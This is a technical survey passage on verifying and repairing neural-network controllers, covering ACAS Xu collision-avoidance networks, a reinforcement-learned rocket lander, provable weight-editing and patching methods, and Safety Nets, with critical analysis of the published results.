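A repair loop can do without the exact region if it has a good way to find individual violations. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, treat this as an optimisation problem. They run a general-purpose optimiser to find the input where the satisfaction function is lowest, with negative values marking violations. The retraining loss is then

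original training loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −satisfaction at counterexample i)

Every penalty weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles each time retraining fails to remove its counterexample. The optimiser can miss violations, so SpecRepair calls a verifier once the optimiser finds no more. If the verifier finds another counterexample, the loop continues.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other tools on 36 ACAS Xu repair tasks, with a limit of three hours each. They also measured agreement with the original networks on random points:

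| Tool | Repaired | Median agreement | Median error in scores | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.0 | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – | Timed out |

nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, repaired one more network than SpecRepair and was far faster. But it changed about one advisory in eight, and its scores ended up nowhere near the originals. DL2 adds the specification to the training loss but has no verifier in the loop, and 33 of its 36 results were still unsafe.

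Of SpecRepair's remaining eight tasks, six timed out and the verifier left two undecided. All 28 successes were repairs of φ2, as were all of nRepair's and DL2's. No tool in the comparison solved any of the other three tasks, which were φ7 on N1,9, φ8 on N2,9, and a combination of five properties on N2,9. The loop of Yang and colleagues repaired both N1,9 and N2,9, so the extra hours of exact analysis were useful for these ACAS Xu networks.

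Lin and colleagues had less success with counterexamples. They retrained eight networks, chosen to cover all ten properties, either on 5,000 points sampled from the properties' input boxes or on counterexamples from a verifier. Most of the networks stayed unsafe, and accuracy sometimes fell sharply. They stopped retraining on counterexamples after 20 epochs without improvement and concluded that this kind of loop is a difficult way to get a safe network. SpecRepair's results suggest that success depends heavily on details such as whether penalties grow when a violation persists. But its successes all concern one property, so they don't refute Lin and colleagues' conclusion for the harder properties.

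### Whether the loop has to end

None of these methods guarantees a safe network. If a loop stops because the verifier finds nothing unsafe, the network is proven safe, provided the verifier is sound. But the loop might never reach that point. On a second benchmark, a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, ART, for example, satisfied 481 of the 500 properties after 100 epochs and stopped improving.

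Boetius and colleagues studied when counterexample-guided repair is guaranteed to end. In their version, each round adds one counterexample to a list, then retrains the network to find the weights that perform best on the original task while giving allowed outputs for every listed input. If the loop ends, its result also solves the full repair problem, because the network performs best among those that are safe on the listed inputs and is safe on all other inputs too.

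The loop always ends for a linear model with a linear specification if the verifier returns the worst violation each time. The worst violation lies at a corner of the input box, and the loop never has to correct the same corner twice, so it needs at most 32 counterexamples for a five-dimensional box. The same argument works for a single ReLU.

It fails for a whole network, where the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues constructed a network and a specification with unbounded inputs for which the loop runs forever, finding counterexamples further and further out. Counterexamples can't keep moving outward when the inputs are bounded, as they are for ACAS Xu, but the researchers could neither prove that the loop ends in that case nor find an example where it doesn't.

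The choice of counterexample matters even for a very simple model. In the model y = θ − x, suppose y must be at least zero for every x from 0 to 1, and the best weight is the smallest θ that works, which is 1. A verifier that returns the worst violation gives x = 1, and the repair takes a single correction. But most verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Suppose one returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each time, retraining raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2, short of the required 1, and the loop never ends.

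Real verifiers don't seem to behave this badly. Boetius and colleagues tried both kinds of verifier on 34 ACAS Xu repairs. Searching for the worst violation usually took fewer rounds, but each search took so much longer that stopping at the first violation was faster overall in most cases.

The loop of Yang and colleagues corrects all the vertices of the unsafe region at once, and they argue that these always include the output furthest from safety. That is true if a single inequality defines the unsafe set, as in the two-input example. It can fail for properties like φ2, which compare one score with several others. Consider a network with one input x from 0 to 1 and these scores:

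- clear of conflict: 1
- weak left: x
- strong right: 1 − x
- weak right and strong left: 0

Clear of conflict must not have the highest score, but it does for every x strictly between 0 and 1. The network is linear, so the unsafe region is one piece with two vertices, x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0 clear of conflict ties with strong right, and at x = 1 it ties with weak left. Both vertices are therefore on the boundary of the unsafe set, and the loss, as the paper defines it, is zero. The worst violation is at x = 0.5, where clear of conflict leads by 0.5. Plain repair would have nothing to correct, and the loop would compute the same unsafe region 100 times and then stop without fixing the network.

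This example is contrived. A piece of a five-dimensional region has many more vertices, and some of them will usually lie well inside the unsafe set, which is consistent with all 35 repairs succeeding. The gap also looks easy to close. For each unsafe piece, one linear program can find the point deepest inside the unsafe set, and the loop could add that point to the vertices before retraining.

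## Repairing a rocket-landing controller trained by trial and error

Repairing the collision-avoidance networks meant training them to reproduce better outputs, either taken from a lookup table or found by moving each unsafe output to the nearest safe one. The rocket lander has no table, and its nearest safe output can be a bad command. Suppose the rocket is tipping to the right, and a rule requires either the engine angle or the side thrust to be negative, the direction that pushes the rocket upright. The network commands an engine angle of 5° and a side thrust of 0.1, both in the wrong direction. The smallest correction moves the side thrust just below zero and leaves the engine angle at 5°. This satisfies the rule, but the rocket keeps tipping over because the engine still pushes it the wrong way.

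Some landing networks do have correct outputs to copy. *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes training them either by imitating a large set of optimal trajectories computed in advance or by collecting reward in simulation. An engineer could repair a network trained by imitation much like HorizontalCAS, by computing new trajectories from the unsafe states. Yang and colleagues trained their network by reward, so they used reward for the repair too.

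### How the controller learns from reward

Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), suits problems with continuous actions. It has three parts:

- The **policy network** is the controller itself. It takes the nine state numbers and outputs the three actions.
- The **value network** takes a state and an action, 12 numbers in all, and estimates the total future reward. Only training uses it.
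- The **experience store** holds up to 400,000 past steps. Each entry records a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′.

Training runs the simulator in episodes, each of which ends when the rocket lands, crashes, leaves the simulated area or tilts too far to recover. The algorithm repeatedly draws random steps from the store and moves the value network's estimate Q(s, a) towards

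r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

π(s′) is the action the policy network would take next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a step earned a reward of 1, the next state has an estimated value of 50 and γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. Q plays the same role as the scores in the ACAS Xu table, with rewards in place of costs. But the table's designers calculated their scores from a known model, whereas DDPG estimates Q from experience.

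The policy network then learns from the value network. For each sampled state, the algorithm computes which small change in the action would raise Q and adjusts the policy's weights to shift its action that way, without needing to know the correct action.

Yang and colleagues trained each controller for 1,000 episodes and obtained three that violated at least one of two safety properties.

### Two properties about tilt

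Both properties concern a rocket that is leaning and not turning back. A negative tilt is a lean to the right.

| | Property 1 | Property 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt θ | −20° to −6° | 6° to 20° |
| Rate of spin ω | Below 0 | 0 or above |
| Previous engine angle φ′ | 0 or below | 0 or above |
| Previous side thrust F′ | 0 or below | 0 or above |
| Required | φ < 0 or F < 0 | φ > 0 or F > 0 |
| Unsafe | φ ≥ 0 and F ≥ 0 | φ ≤ 0 and F ≤ 0 |

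Here φ is the new engine angle, which can go up to 15° either way, and F is the new side thrust. The other five inputs (position, velocity and previous engine power) can take any value. Each unsafe set depends only on the signs of two outputs, so the exact method applies.

### The repair loop

Each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the exact unsafe input region for both properties. Stop if both regions are empty and the average reward has not fallen by more than 20%.
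2. Take the vertices of every unsafe piece. Each vertex is a complete state of the rocket.
3. Start one episode from each vertex, with the network in control. Give a penalty of −30 at every step where the action violates a property.
4. Save these steps in a second store. Train both networks on a random mix of old and new experience.
5. Go back to step 1.

The penalty equals the lowest reward that Yang and colleagues report for a single step of the original training. It lowers the value network's estimate for the unsafe action, which pushes the policy away from that action. The old experience keeps ordinary landings in the training data, much as the original task's data did in minimal repair. The 2022 paper leaves out the reward condition in step 1, but the two versions have the same results.

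This has an advantage over copying the nearest safe output because the episode continues after the first command, so the network also learns from what happens next. A correction that satisfies the property but tips the rocket over earns little reward.

The penalty is the same for an action barely inside the unsafe set as for one with both controls set fully the wrong way. It also discourages unsafe actions without ruling them out. If an unsafe action led to more than 30 points of extra reward later, the policy with the highest total reward would still choose it. The safety guarantee therefore comes entirely from the check in step 1.

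Some of the starting states may also be useless for learning to land. A vertex can combine extreme values that rarely or never occur together, such as a very low altitude and the fastest descent seen in training. No controller could land the rocket safely from that state, although the network can still learn which way to steer.

### Fifteen repairs of three networks

Yang and colleagues repaired each of the three networks five times, starting from the original each time. All 15 repaired networks met both properties. They measured the change in performance as the relative change in average reward over 1,000 test episodes.

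| Network | Rounds | Total time | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 302–884 s | +6.3%, +8.8%, +7.9%, +7.8%, +8.5% |
| 2 | 3, 6, 4, 3, 4 | 620–1,308 s | +4.8%, +1.2%, −8.4%, +2.5%, −0.1% |
| 3 | 2, 3, 3, 2, 5 | 446–2,633 s | +5.3%, +8.5%, −3.3%, +7.3%, −16.5% |

The number of rounds appears to include the first check. The first repair of network 1 is listed as three rounds but took only two retrainings. The original network violated only property 1. The first retraining shrank the set of unsafe outputs, and the second eliminated it.

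The average reward rose in 11 of the 15 repairs, but making the networks safer may not be the cause. As on HorizontalCAS, the repair also gave each network more training, and Yang and colleagues don't report a run with the same extra episodes but no penalties. Nearly all of the average gain comes from network 1, whose original training may have ended too early. The five changes in reward average zero for network 2 and +0.3% for network 3.

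They call the losses "trivial", which is hard to accept for a drop of 16.5%. The same network gained 8.5% in another attempt, so the outcome depends heavily on chance. An engineer could reasonably run the repair several times and keep the best result, since every finished repair has the same proof.

One of the times also looks wrong. The fastest repair of network 3 is reported to have taken 446 seconds in total, but a separate table lists 701 seconds for its reachability analysis alone.

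### Why fixing one property could break the other

Repairing one property of the rocket lander occasionally broke the other, which did not happen on HorizontalCAS. Yang and colleagues suggest this happened because the rocket's two input regions are next to each other but require different actions, so a correction in one can easily spread into the other.

The boxes are close. They are identical in five of the nine inputs, meet at zero in three more (the rate of spin and the two previous commands), and are 12° apart in the last, the tilt.

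A one-line controller shows how this causes trouble. Suppose the side thrusters are off and the engine angle is

φ = θ/2 + c

With c = 4°, the engine points the wrong way for tilts from −8° to −6°, which violates property 1. Retraining lowers c, and any value between −3° and 3° satisfies both properties. If training overshoots to −4°, the controller satisfies property 1 but violates property 2, because the engine points the wrong way for tilts from 6° to 8°.

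On HorizontalCAS, the boxes were far apart. All three properties also shared one unsafe set, so a correction that spread from one box to another would have pushed the scores in the same direction. The experiments can't show whether the distance or the shared unsafe set mattered more.

The loop checks both properties in every round, so it can't stop while the second fault remains. But it can only catch faults that some property describes. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, raise this as a general objection to retraining, because retraining changes a controller everywhere and may introduce new failures.

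### What the two properties allow

The properties are much too weak to guarantee that the rocket won't tip over, which is their purpose, mainly because they join their conditions with "or". Property 1 forbids only one of the four combinations of signs for the engine angle and side thrust. When the rocket leans right, for example, an engine angle of −0.01° satisfies the property even if the side thrusters are firing at full power in the wrong direction.

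The properties also do not account for the power of the main engine. Even an angle of −15° provides almost no correction if the engine is nearly off.

The limits on the previous commands leave an even larger gap. Property 1 applies only if neither previous command pushed the rocket further to the right, so if the engine or the side thrusters were already doing so, the property allows any command. A controller could therefore push the wrong way with both the engine and the thrusters as the tilt passes 6°, continue until the tilt reaches 20°, and never violate either property.

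A controller that only repeated its previous commands would satisfy the properties except where both commands were exactly zero. In effect, the properties forbid abandoning or reversing both corrections at once while the rocket is still tipping over.

Some of this freedom may be justified. A rocket has to lean to move sideways, and this one has to follow a moving barge, so a rule that both controls must always oppose the tilt could make a good landing harder.

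The exact method could still check a stricter rule. For example, property 1 could require an engine angle of −3° or less, an engine power of at least 0.3, and no side thrust the wrong way. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the network's outputs for engine power, engine angle and side thrust before the hyperbolic tangent, this becomes

y₁ ≥ −0.424, y₂ ≤ −0.203, y₃ ≤ 0

The unsafe set is then a union of three regions with flat boundaries. The most natural rule would be that the combined turning force must oppose the tilt. That force is the engine's power times the sine of its angle, plus the side thrust, so the rule's boundary is curved and the method can't use the rule directly.

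**The proof covers a limited range of states.** Five of the nine inputs have no upper limit in the simulator: both position coordinates, both velocities and the rate of spin. Reachability analysis needs a bounded range for each input, so Yang and colleagues restricted these five to the ranges that the original controller had explored in training. Neither version of their paper lists the limits. If a gust makes the rocket spin faster than it ever did in training, the proof no longer applies, even though a guarantee would be most useful then.

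**The proof covers only the signs of two commands at a single moment.** A repaired network could satisfy both properties and still miss the barge, hit it too fast, or tip over after correcting too weakly. The only evidence about whole flights is the average reward, and the published results don't include how often the rockets landed.

### Other neural landing controllers

The rocket-lander tests of Li and colleagues used the same two properties, so their probability bounds share the properties' weaknesses.

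Testing measures landing success more directly. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026) describes a controller trained in three stages: the distant approach, the soft descent near the pad, and the complete landing. The controller had to cope with wind that it couldn't measure directly. It landed successfully in 96,656 of 100,000 simulated flights, a success rate of 96.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 percentage points either way. About one flight in 30 therefore failed. The estimate applies only to a simulator with simplified flight dynamics, and the paper doesn't prove any properties of the controller.

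In *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows*, Izzo, Origer and colleagues (2025) came closer to a proof for a network that lands a spacecraft on comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko. The network has about 2,500 parameters and learned by imitating optimal trajectories. Their requirement applied to the flight rather than to a single command. At 250 metres above the surface, the spacecraft's speed relative to the comet had to be at most 0.5 metres per second in at least 99% of cases. The starting position could be off by 25 metres and the spacecraft's mass by 0.1 kilograms.

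A polynomial approximated the whole flight by mapping small changes in the starting state to changes in the state at 250 metres. With every starting error in the allowed range equally likely, the polynomial gave a speed below 0.23 metres per second in 99.76% of cases. An earlier paper, *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (2024), applied the same idea to a landing on the asteroid Psyche, checking the state at an altitude of one kilometre.

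The comet result is much closer to what an engineer would want to know than the two tilt properties are. But a polynomial is only an approximation, so Izzo and colleagues confirmed its accuracy with simulations. They say that a fully rigorous proof remains an open problem in general. The analysis also stops 250 metres above the comet, so it doesn't cover touchdown.

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) checked whether the lander's tilt would be below 6°, 9° or 18° after a given number of steps, on a version of the lunar lander with wind. Their network has two layers of 32 units and a memory of earlier steps. They used a piecewise linear approximation of the lander's motion. The first step took at most 0.1 seconds to check, and the tenth took 396 to 553 seconds, depending on the tilt limit. The best earlier method took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds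 for the tenth step. The standard lunar lander runs at 50 steps per second, so ten steps cover only a fifth of a second of flight.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports a proof about a complete manoeuvre for a simpler task, docking one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. Its team and researchers at Stanford verified that, from any starting point in a bounded region, the network eventually docks the spacecraft at or below a safe speed. The report calls this state of the art, but adds that such methods still work only for systems with few inputs and actions and relatively simple dynamics.

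## Editing weights or adding patches to guarantee a fix

Every repair described so far retrains the network, which must then pass verification before it counts as safe. Provable repair methods try to avoid repeated retraining and verification by expressing the requirement as constraints on the new weights, or on a small addition to the network, and solving them. Any solution meets the requirement by construction. The fix can still change the network's behaviour on other inputs, and the methods differ greatly in how much they change it.

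### Minimal weight changes found by a verifier

A verifier normally takes a network with fixed weights and searches for an input. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead hold fixed an input on which the network is wrong and search for weight changes that correct the error.

Their example is a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

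h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

The score for label 1 is h₁ − h₂, the score for label 2 is h₂ − h₁, and the higher score wins. At the input (3, 4), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so label 2 wins. Suppose the right answer is label 1. If w₁ to w₄ are the changes to the four weights in the first layer, the hidden units at (3, 4) become

h₁ = max(0, 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5)

h₂ = max(0, 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

This is again a ReLU network, but its inputs are now the weight changes, so an ordinary verifier can check whether changing each weight by at most δ can make label 1 score as high as label 2. Repeating the check with different values of δ finds the smallest δ that works, which is 2/7 here. Lowering both weights into h₂ by 2/7 makes h₂ zero and ties the scores.

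The method changes only one layer, because unknown weights in two layers would multiply each other. Refaeli and Katz (2021) extended it to several layers in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*.

Correcting one input does not satisfy a specification that covers a whole box of inputs. Goldberger and colleagues therefore keep a list of faulty inputs, find the smallest change that corrects all of them, run a verifier on the result and add any new counterexample to the list. Each round is harder because every input on the list adds another copy of the network to the verification problem. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that this method had repaired only three points on an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days.

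The output layer is much easier to edit. No ReLU comes after it, so the outputs depend linearly on its weights and a linear program can find the smallest change. But every input passes through the output layer, so a small change there can make the network much less accurate. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, tested networks that Goldberger and colleagues had modified to give new labels to chosen images. The original network recognised 96.8% of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell to 87.5% when the network was modified for one image, 57.1% for five, and 6.7% for 25, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

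### Decoupled networks

Hidden layers are hard to edit because each weight affects both the slopes of the network's linear pieces and the positions of the boundaries between them.

The one-unit controller's turn rate is max(0, 6 − 2d), where d is the distance in miles, so it fails the requirement to turn faster than 3 degrees per second within two miles. Changing the slope from −2 to −1.45 fixes this by raising the turn rate at two miles from 2 to 3.1. But it also moves the kink, the distance at which turning begins, from 3 miles to 4.1, so the aircraft now turns for more distant traffic. In a deep network, moving one kink can switch later units on or off, and the output no longer changes linearly with the weight.

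Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two jobs by giving the network two copies of its weights. The "activation channel" runs as before but determines only which units are on. The "value channel" computes the output, and each of its units passes on its value exactly when the matching unit in the activation channel is on. The copies start out identical, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair then changes only the value channel, so the kinks stay where they were.

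With the on-off pattern fixed, the output at any given input depends linearly on any one layer's weights. Solving a linear program therefore either finds the smallest change to that layer that puts the output for every listed input inside the allowed set, or proves that no such change exists.

The same idea extends to polytopes. The repair does not move the network's linear regions, so the repaired network is still linear on each one. If the allowed outputs form a convex set, all the outputs from a region lie in it exactly when the outputs at the region's vertices do. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these vertices "key points". The two-input example has four triangular regions, so 12 key points cover every input in the square. Each triangle needs its own constraint at a shared corner because the repaired function can take different values on the two sides of a boundary.

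That is also the main drawback. In the one-unit controller, the decoupled repair uses the line 6 − 1.45d up to three miles, where the original unit switches off. The turn rate then drops from 1.65 degrees per second to zero at exactly three miles. The output of a ReLU network never jumps like this, and an aircraft staying near that distance would receive a command that switches on and off.

The allowed outputs must also form a single polytope. "Strong right must win" fits directly because it is four inequalities that must all hold. φ2, the property that clear of conflict must not have the highest score, needs only one of four inequalities to hold. A linear program can't express that choice, so someone has to pick an inequality in advance, and a poor pick makes the change larger than necessary. Repair by retraining requires the unsafe set to be the single polytope instead, so there φ2 fits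 directly and "strong right must win" does not.

### Ten slices of an ACAS Xu network

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on N2,9, the network that violates φ8, which requires the network to advise either clear of conflict or weak left. Their software for computing linear regions could handle only two-dimensional inputs on a network of this size, so they repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional box.

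The slices contained over 150,000 key points, and the repair took 21.2 seconds, including 7 for the linear program. The repair worked only on the output layer, and solving the linear program for each of the other layers proved that no repair existed there. Because the output layer comes after all the ReLUs, changing it doesn't require the second channel, so the repaired network is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network with no jumps.

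They also tested inputs outside the ten slices:

| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Other violations of φ8 corrected | 5,176 of 5,466 | 5,250 of 5,466 |
| Correct inputs that became wrong | 0 of 5,466 | 650 of 5,466 |
| Time | 21 seconds | 78 minutes (stopped) |

Fine-tuning, which continues training on points sampled from the slices, increased the number of errors even on those points, from 3 to 181.

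The provable repair left 290 known violations, so the repaired network still fails φ8. Its guarantee covers only the ten slices, which have no volume in five dimensions. Yang and colleagues' retraining loop took about an hour on the same network, but ended with a proof for the whole box. Their method computes linear pieces in five dimensions, so decoupling does not have to be limited to slices. However, every extra vertex adds constraints to the linear program.

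There may also be a gap in the guarantee on the slices. Since φ8 allows either of two advisories, Sotoudeh and Thakur made it stricter by choosing one of them as the required winner at each key point. This is safe only if all the vertices of a linear region have the same required winner. Suppose the lowest score wins, as in ACAS Xu, and two vertices of one region have these scores:

| | First vertex | Second vertex | Halfway between |
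|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak left | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both vertices satisfy φ8, but weak right is the selected advisory halfway between them. The paper describes a separate choice for each key point, which would allow this, but the code may make one choice for each region.

### REASSURE: a patch for each faulty region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small "patch network" to the output for each faulty linear region. Each patch is designed to be zero almost everywhere outside its region.

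A patch has two parts. The first is a linear function plus a constant, p(x), that brings the region's outputs into the allowed set. A linear program chooses p so that its largest value on the region, positive or negative, is as small as possible. The second part is a "support network" that outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. For each inequality that defines the region, let s be the amount by which an input satisfies it, so that s is negative if the input violates it. Two ReLUs compute

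g(s) = max(0, γs + 1) − max(0, γs)

This is 1 when s is zero or more, and 0 once s is below −1/γ. With γ = 10, it drops from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.1. For a region with m inequalities, the support network is

G = max(0, g(s₁) + … + g(sₘ) − m + 1)

which is 1 if all the inequalities hold and 0 if any of them fails by 1/γ or more. The patch combines the two parts:

max(0, p + KG − K) − max(0, −p + KG − K)

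K is a constant at least as large as the maximum absolute value of p. Inside the region, G is 1, so the patch equals p. Where G is 0, both terms are zero and the output doesn't change. The repaired network is still a continuous ReLU network.

If two faulty regions touch, their patches would add up along the shared boundary. REASSURE avoids this by applying the first region's patch to both regions, then adding to the second region only the difference between the two patches.

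The paper's small example contains a mistake, though it doesn't affect the method. The network computes max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, and its output must stay between 0 and 2. Where both units are on, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The printed patch, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, lowers the output there to 2, but it also lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4), another corner of the same region, from 0 to −0.3, which violates the specification. Multiplying the region's output by two-thirds would work, and the largest change to the output would be no greater than the printed patch's.

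Fu and Li compared REASSURE with decoupled networks on a HorizontalCAS network that had 87 faulty linear regions. The specification required a strong right turn advisory when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. They measured accuracy against the training data, on which the original network scored 97.9%. To measure side effects, they counted how many of the 79 correct regions became incorrect in the mirror-image situation, where the intruder approaches from the right.

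| Regions repaired | REASSURE: accuracy | Decoupled, first layer: accuracy (regions broken) | Decoupled, last layer: accuracy (regions broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% (4%) | 71.4% (16%) |
| 20 | 98.1% | 83.1% (8%) | 70.5% (66%) |
| 50 | 98.1% | 83.8% (8%) | 70.5% (66%) |
| 87 | 97.8% | 85.6% (0%) | 70.5% (66%) |

REASSURE broke none of the 79 regions. The last-layer results also cast doubt on the finding that editing the same layer of N2,9 caused no damage. Sotoudeh and Thakur appear to have drawn their test points from the same part of the input space as the repair, so they could have missed damage elsewhere.

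REASSURE's accuracy fell slightly between 50 and 87 repairs. The loss probably comes from the repaired regions, since the patches barely affect other inputs. In those regions, the specification may require a strong right advisory where the lookup table gives a different one.

REASSURE repaired all 87 regions in 2.5 seconds, while repair with the decoupled network took 26 seconds. Listing vertices took 25 of those seconds, using a tool that Fu and Li had added themselves, and the decoupled network's linear program took less than a second. REASSURE avoids listing vertices by reformulating its linear program, which matters more as the number of inputs grows.

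Each patch adds 66 parameters on average to a network of about 3,000, so 87 patches nearly triple its size. Decoupling doubles the size regardless of how many regions need repair, so it gives a smaller network than patching when there are more than about 45 regions.

Fu and Li prove that a patch cannot make a correct neighbouring region incorrect if γ is large enough, but they do not show how to calculate a sufficient value. An engineer would have to choose a value and run a verifier on the patched network. A large γ also makes the output change steeply at the edge of the patch, so the command can still change abruptly even though it is continuous.

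### Keeping the architecture

A decoupled network no longer works like a standard ReLU network, and REASSURE's patches add new units. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) changes only the existing weights, so the repaired network keeps the original layers and connections. The guarantee still covers whole polytopes, which the user describes by their vertices.

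In an ordinary network, though, changing a weight can move the kinks, so the old key points may no longer be enough. One solution is to require each unit to be either on at every vertex of the polytope or off at every vertex. If the network is linear up to a unit and the unit's input has the same sign at every vertex, the input has that sign throughout the polytope. The whole network is then linear on the polytope, and the vertices are again enough. This works well for a small polytope but is crude for a large one. In the two-input example, applying it to the whole square would remove both kinks.

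Tao and colleagues tested their tool on digit recognition, photographs and ACAS Xu. They report that it was more efficient and scaled better than decoupled networks and REASSURE, and that it corrected more of the similar faults outside the repaired set.

Later work has mostly moved away from controllers. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) applies architecture-preserving repair to a much larger type of image-recognition network and gives a guarantee for a list of images. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extracts rules of the form "if these units are on and those are off, the output is correct", which can guide a repair when no one has specified the correct outputs.

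The most relevant newer method for controllers comes from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), although it was designed for fairness: a network should give the same decision to people who differ only in attributes such as gender or age. The repair must hold on a continuous set of inputs around each person. The method bounds the values that enter the output layer, then solves for output weights that are safe for everything within those bounds, without listing the linear regions.

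As with ART, loose bounds force a larger change than the fault requires. Linear relaxation of the ReLUs reduces the excess, so Ma and colleagues use it in the final step. In the two-input example, it would multiply the output weights by about 0.49, compared with 0.37 for intervals and 0.74 for exact analysis. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a collision-avoidance network, but it could in principle cover a full five-dimensional box, whereas decoupling covered only slices.

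Other researchers give up the guarantee to handle larger networks. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate which units contribute most to a fault, then search for better weights for those units alone. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%, but the method doesn't prove that the fault is gone.

### Side effects in the two-input example

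Several of these methods look for the smallest change to the weights, although that is a poor measure of how much the network's behaviour changes. The two-input example shows how poor. The specification forbids outputs of 0.75 or more, and each of these four repairs lowers the maximum output from 1 to 0.74:

| Repair | Total change to existing weights and constants | Inputs whose output changes | Average change in output |
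|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the output constant by 0.26 | 0.26 | 100% | 0.26 |
| Lower the output constant and both output weights by 0.13 | 0.39 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Multiply both output weights by 0.74 | 0.52 | 75% | 0.09 |
| Cap the output at 0.74 | None | 15% | 0.02 |

A linear program that minimises the total change to the output layer would choose the first repair, which alters every output. If it minimised the largest change to any single number, it would choose the second, which also alters every output. Scaling the weights spares the left triangle, where the output is zero. The cap replaces y with

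y − max(0, y − 0.74)

This takes one extra ReLU and changes only the unsafe inputs, plus a narrow strip where the output is between 0.74 and 0.75.

Fu and Li measure a repair by the largest change in output instead of the change in weights. This measure doesn't distinguish these four repairs either, because the largest change is 0.26 in each. Their method, REASSURE, would change the output for about 75% of the inputs here, because three of the four triangles contain unsafe inputs and it patches the whole of a faulty region, including the safe part. This matters less in a network with many small regions.

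A cap works well here because the rule is a fixed limit on one output across the whole square. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* similarly replaces forbidden outputs at run time for ACAS Xu. If a rule applies only in one region of the input space, enforcing it also requires checking whether the input is in that region, and the output can jump at the region's boundary.

### Safety Nets: storing the wrong answers

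A Safety Net is an even simpler option when the correct answers are in a table. It leaves the network unchanged and stores every table entry that the network gets wrong. In flight, the system checks this short list of exceptions first and runs the network only if the current state is not on it. The system gives the right answer for every state in the table even if the network is poor, but a poorer network makes the list longer.

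In their August 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran each network on every table entry, so they knew all of its errors.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
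| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The reduction from the 4 GiB needed for a table-based ACAS X is almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical. Looking up an advisory takes less than 0.1 milliseconds of the one second available.

The comparison is misleading, though, because the 4 GiB figure is for a much larger system. The HorizontalCAS tables have about 2.15 million entries, and storing all five scores for each entry at four bytes per score would take 41 MiB. The Safety Net stores only the winning advisory for each entry. A plain list of these at one byte each would take 2.05 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net, and give identical answers. The same list for VerticalCAS would take 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for its Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS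 Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but the HorizontalCAS networks alone are larger than the 2.05 MiB list.

The networks save no memory for these two small systems. They might save memory for the full ACAS Xu, which has a much larger table, but only if they could match that table as closely, and nobody has tested this. Christensen and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for certified equipment.

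Discarding the scores also means that a Safety Net can't average them over uncertain sensor readings, as ACAS Xu does.

The guarantee of 100% agreement also applies only at the table's grid points. In flight, the Safety Net rounds each state to the nearest grid point instead of interpolating. HorizontalCAS has 41 bearings, which are 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, neighbouring grid positions are therefore about 1,570 feet apart, and between them the Safety Net's advice can differ from that of the interpolated table.

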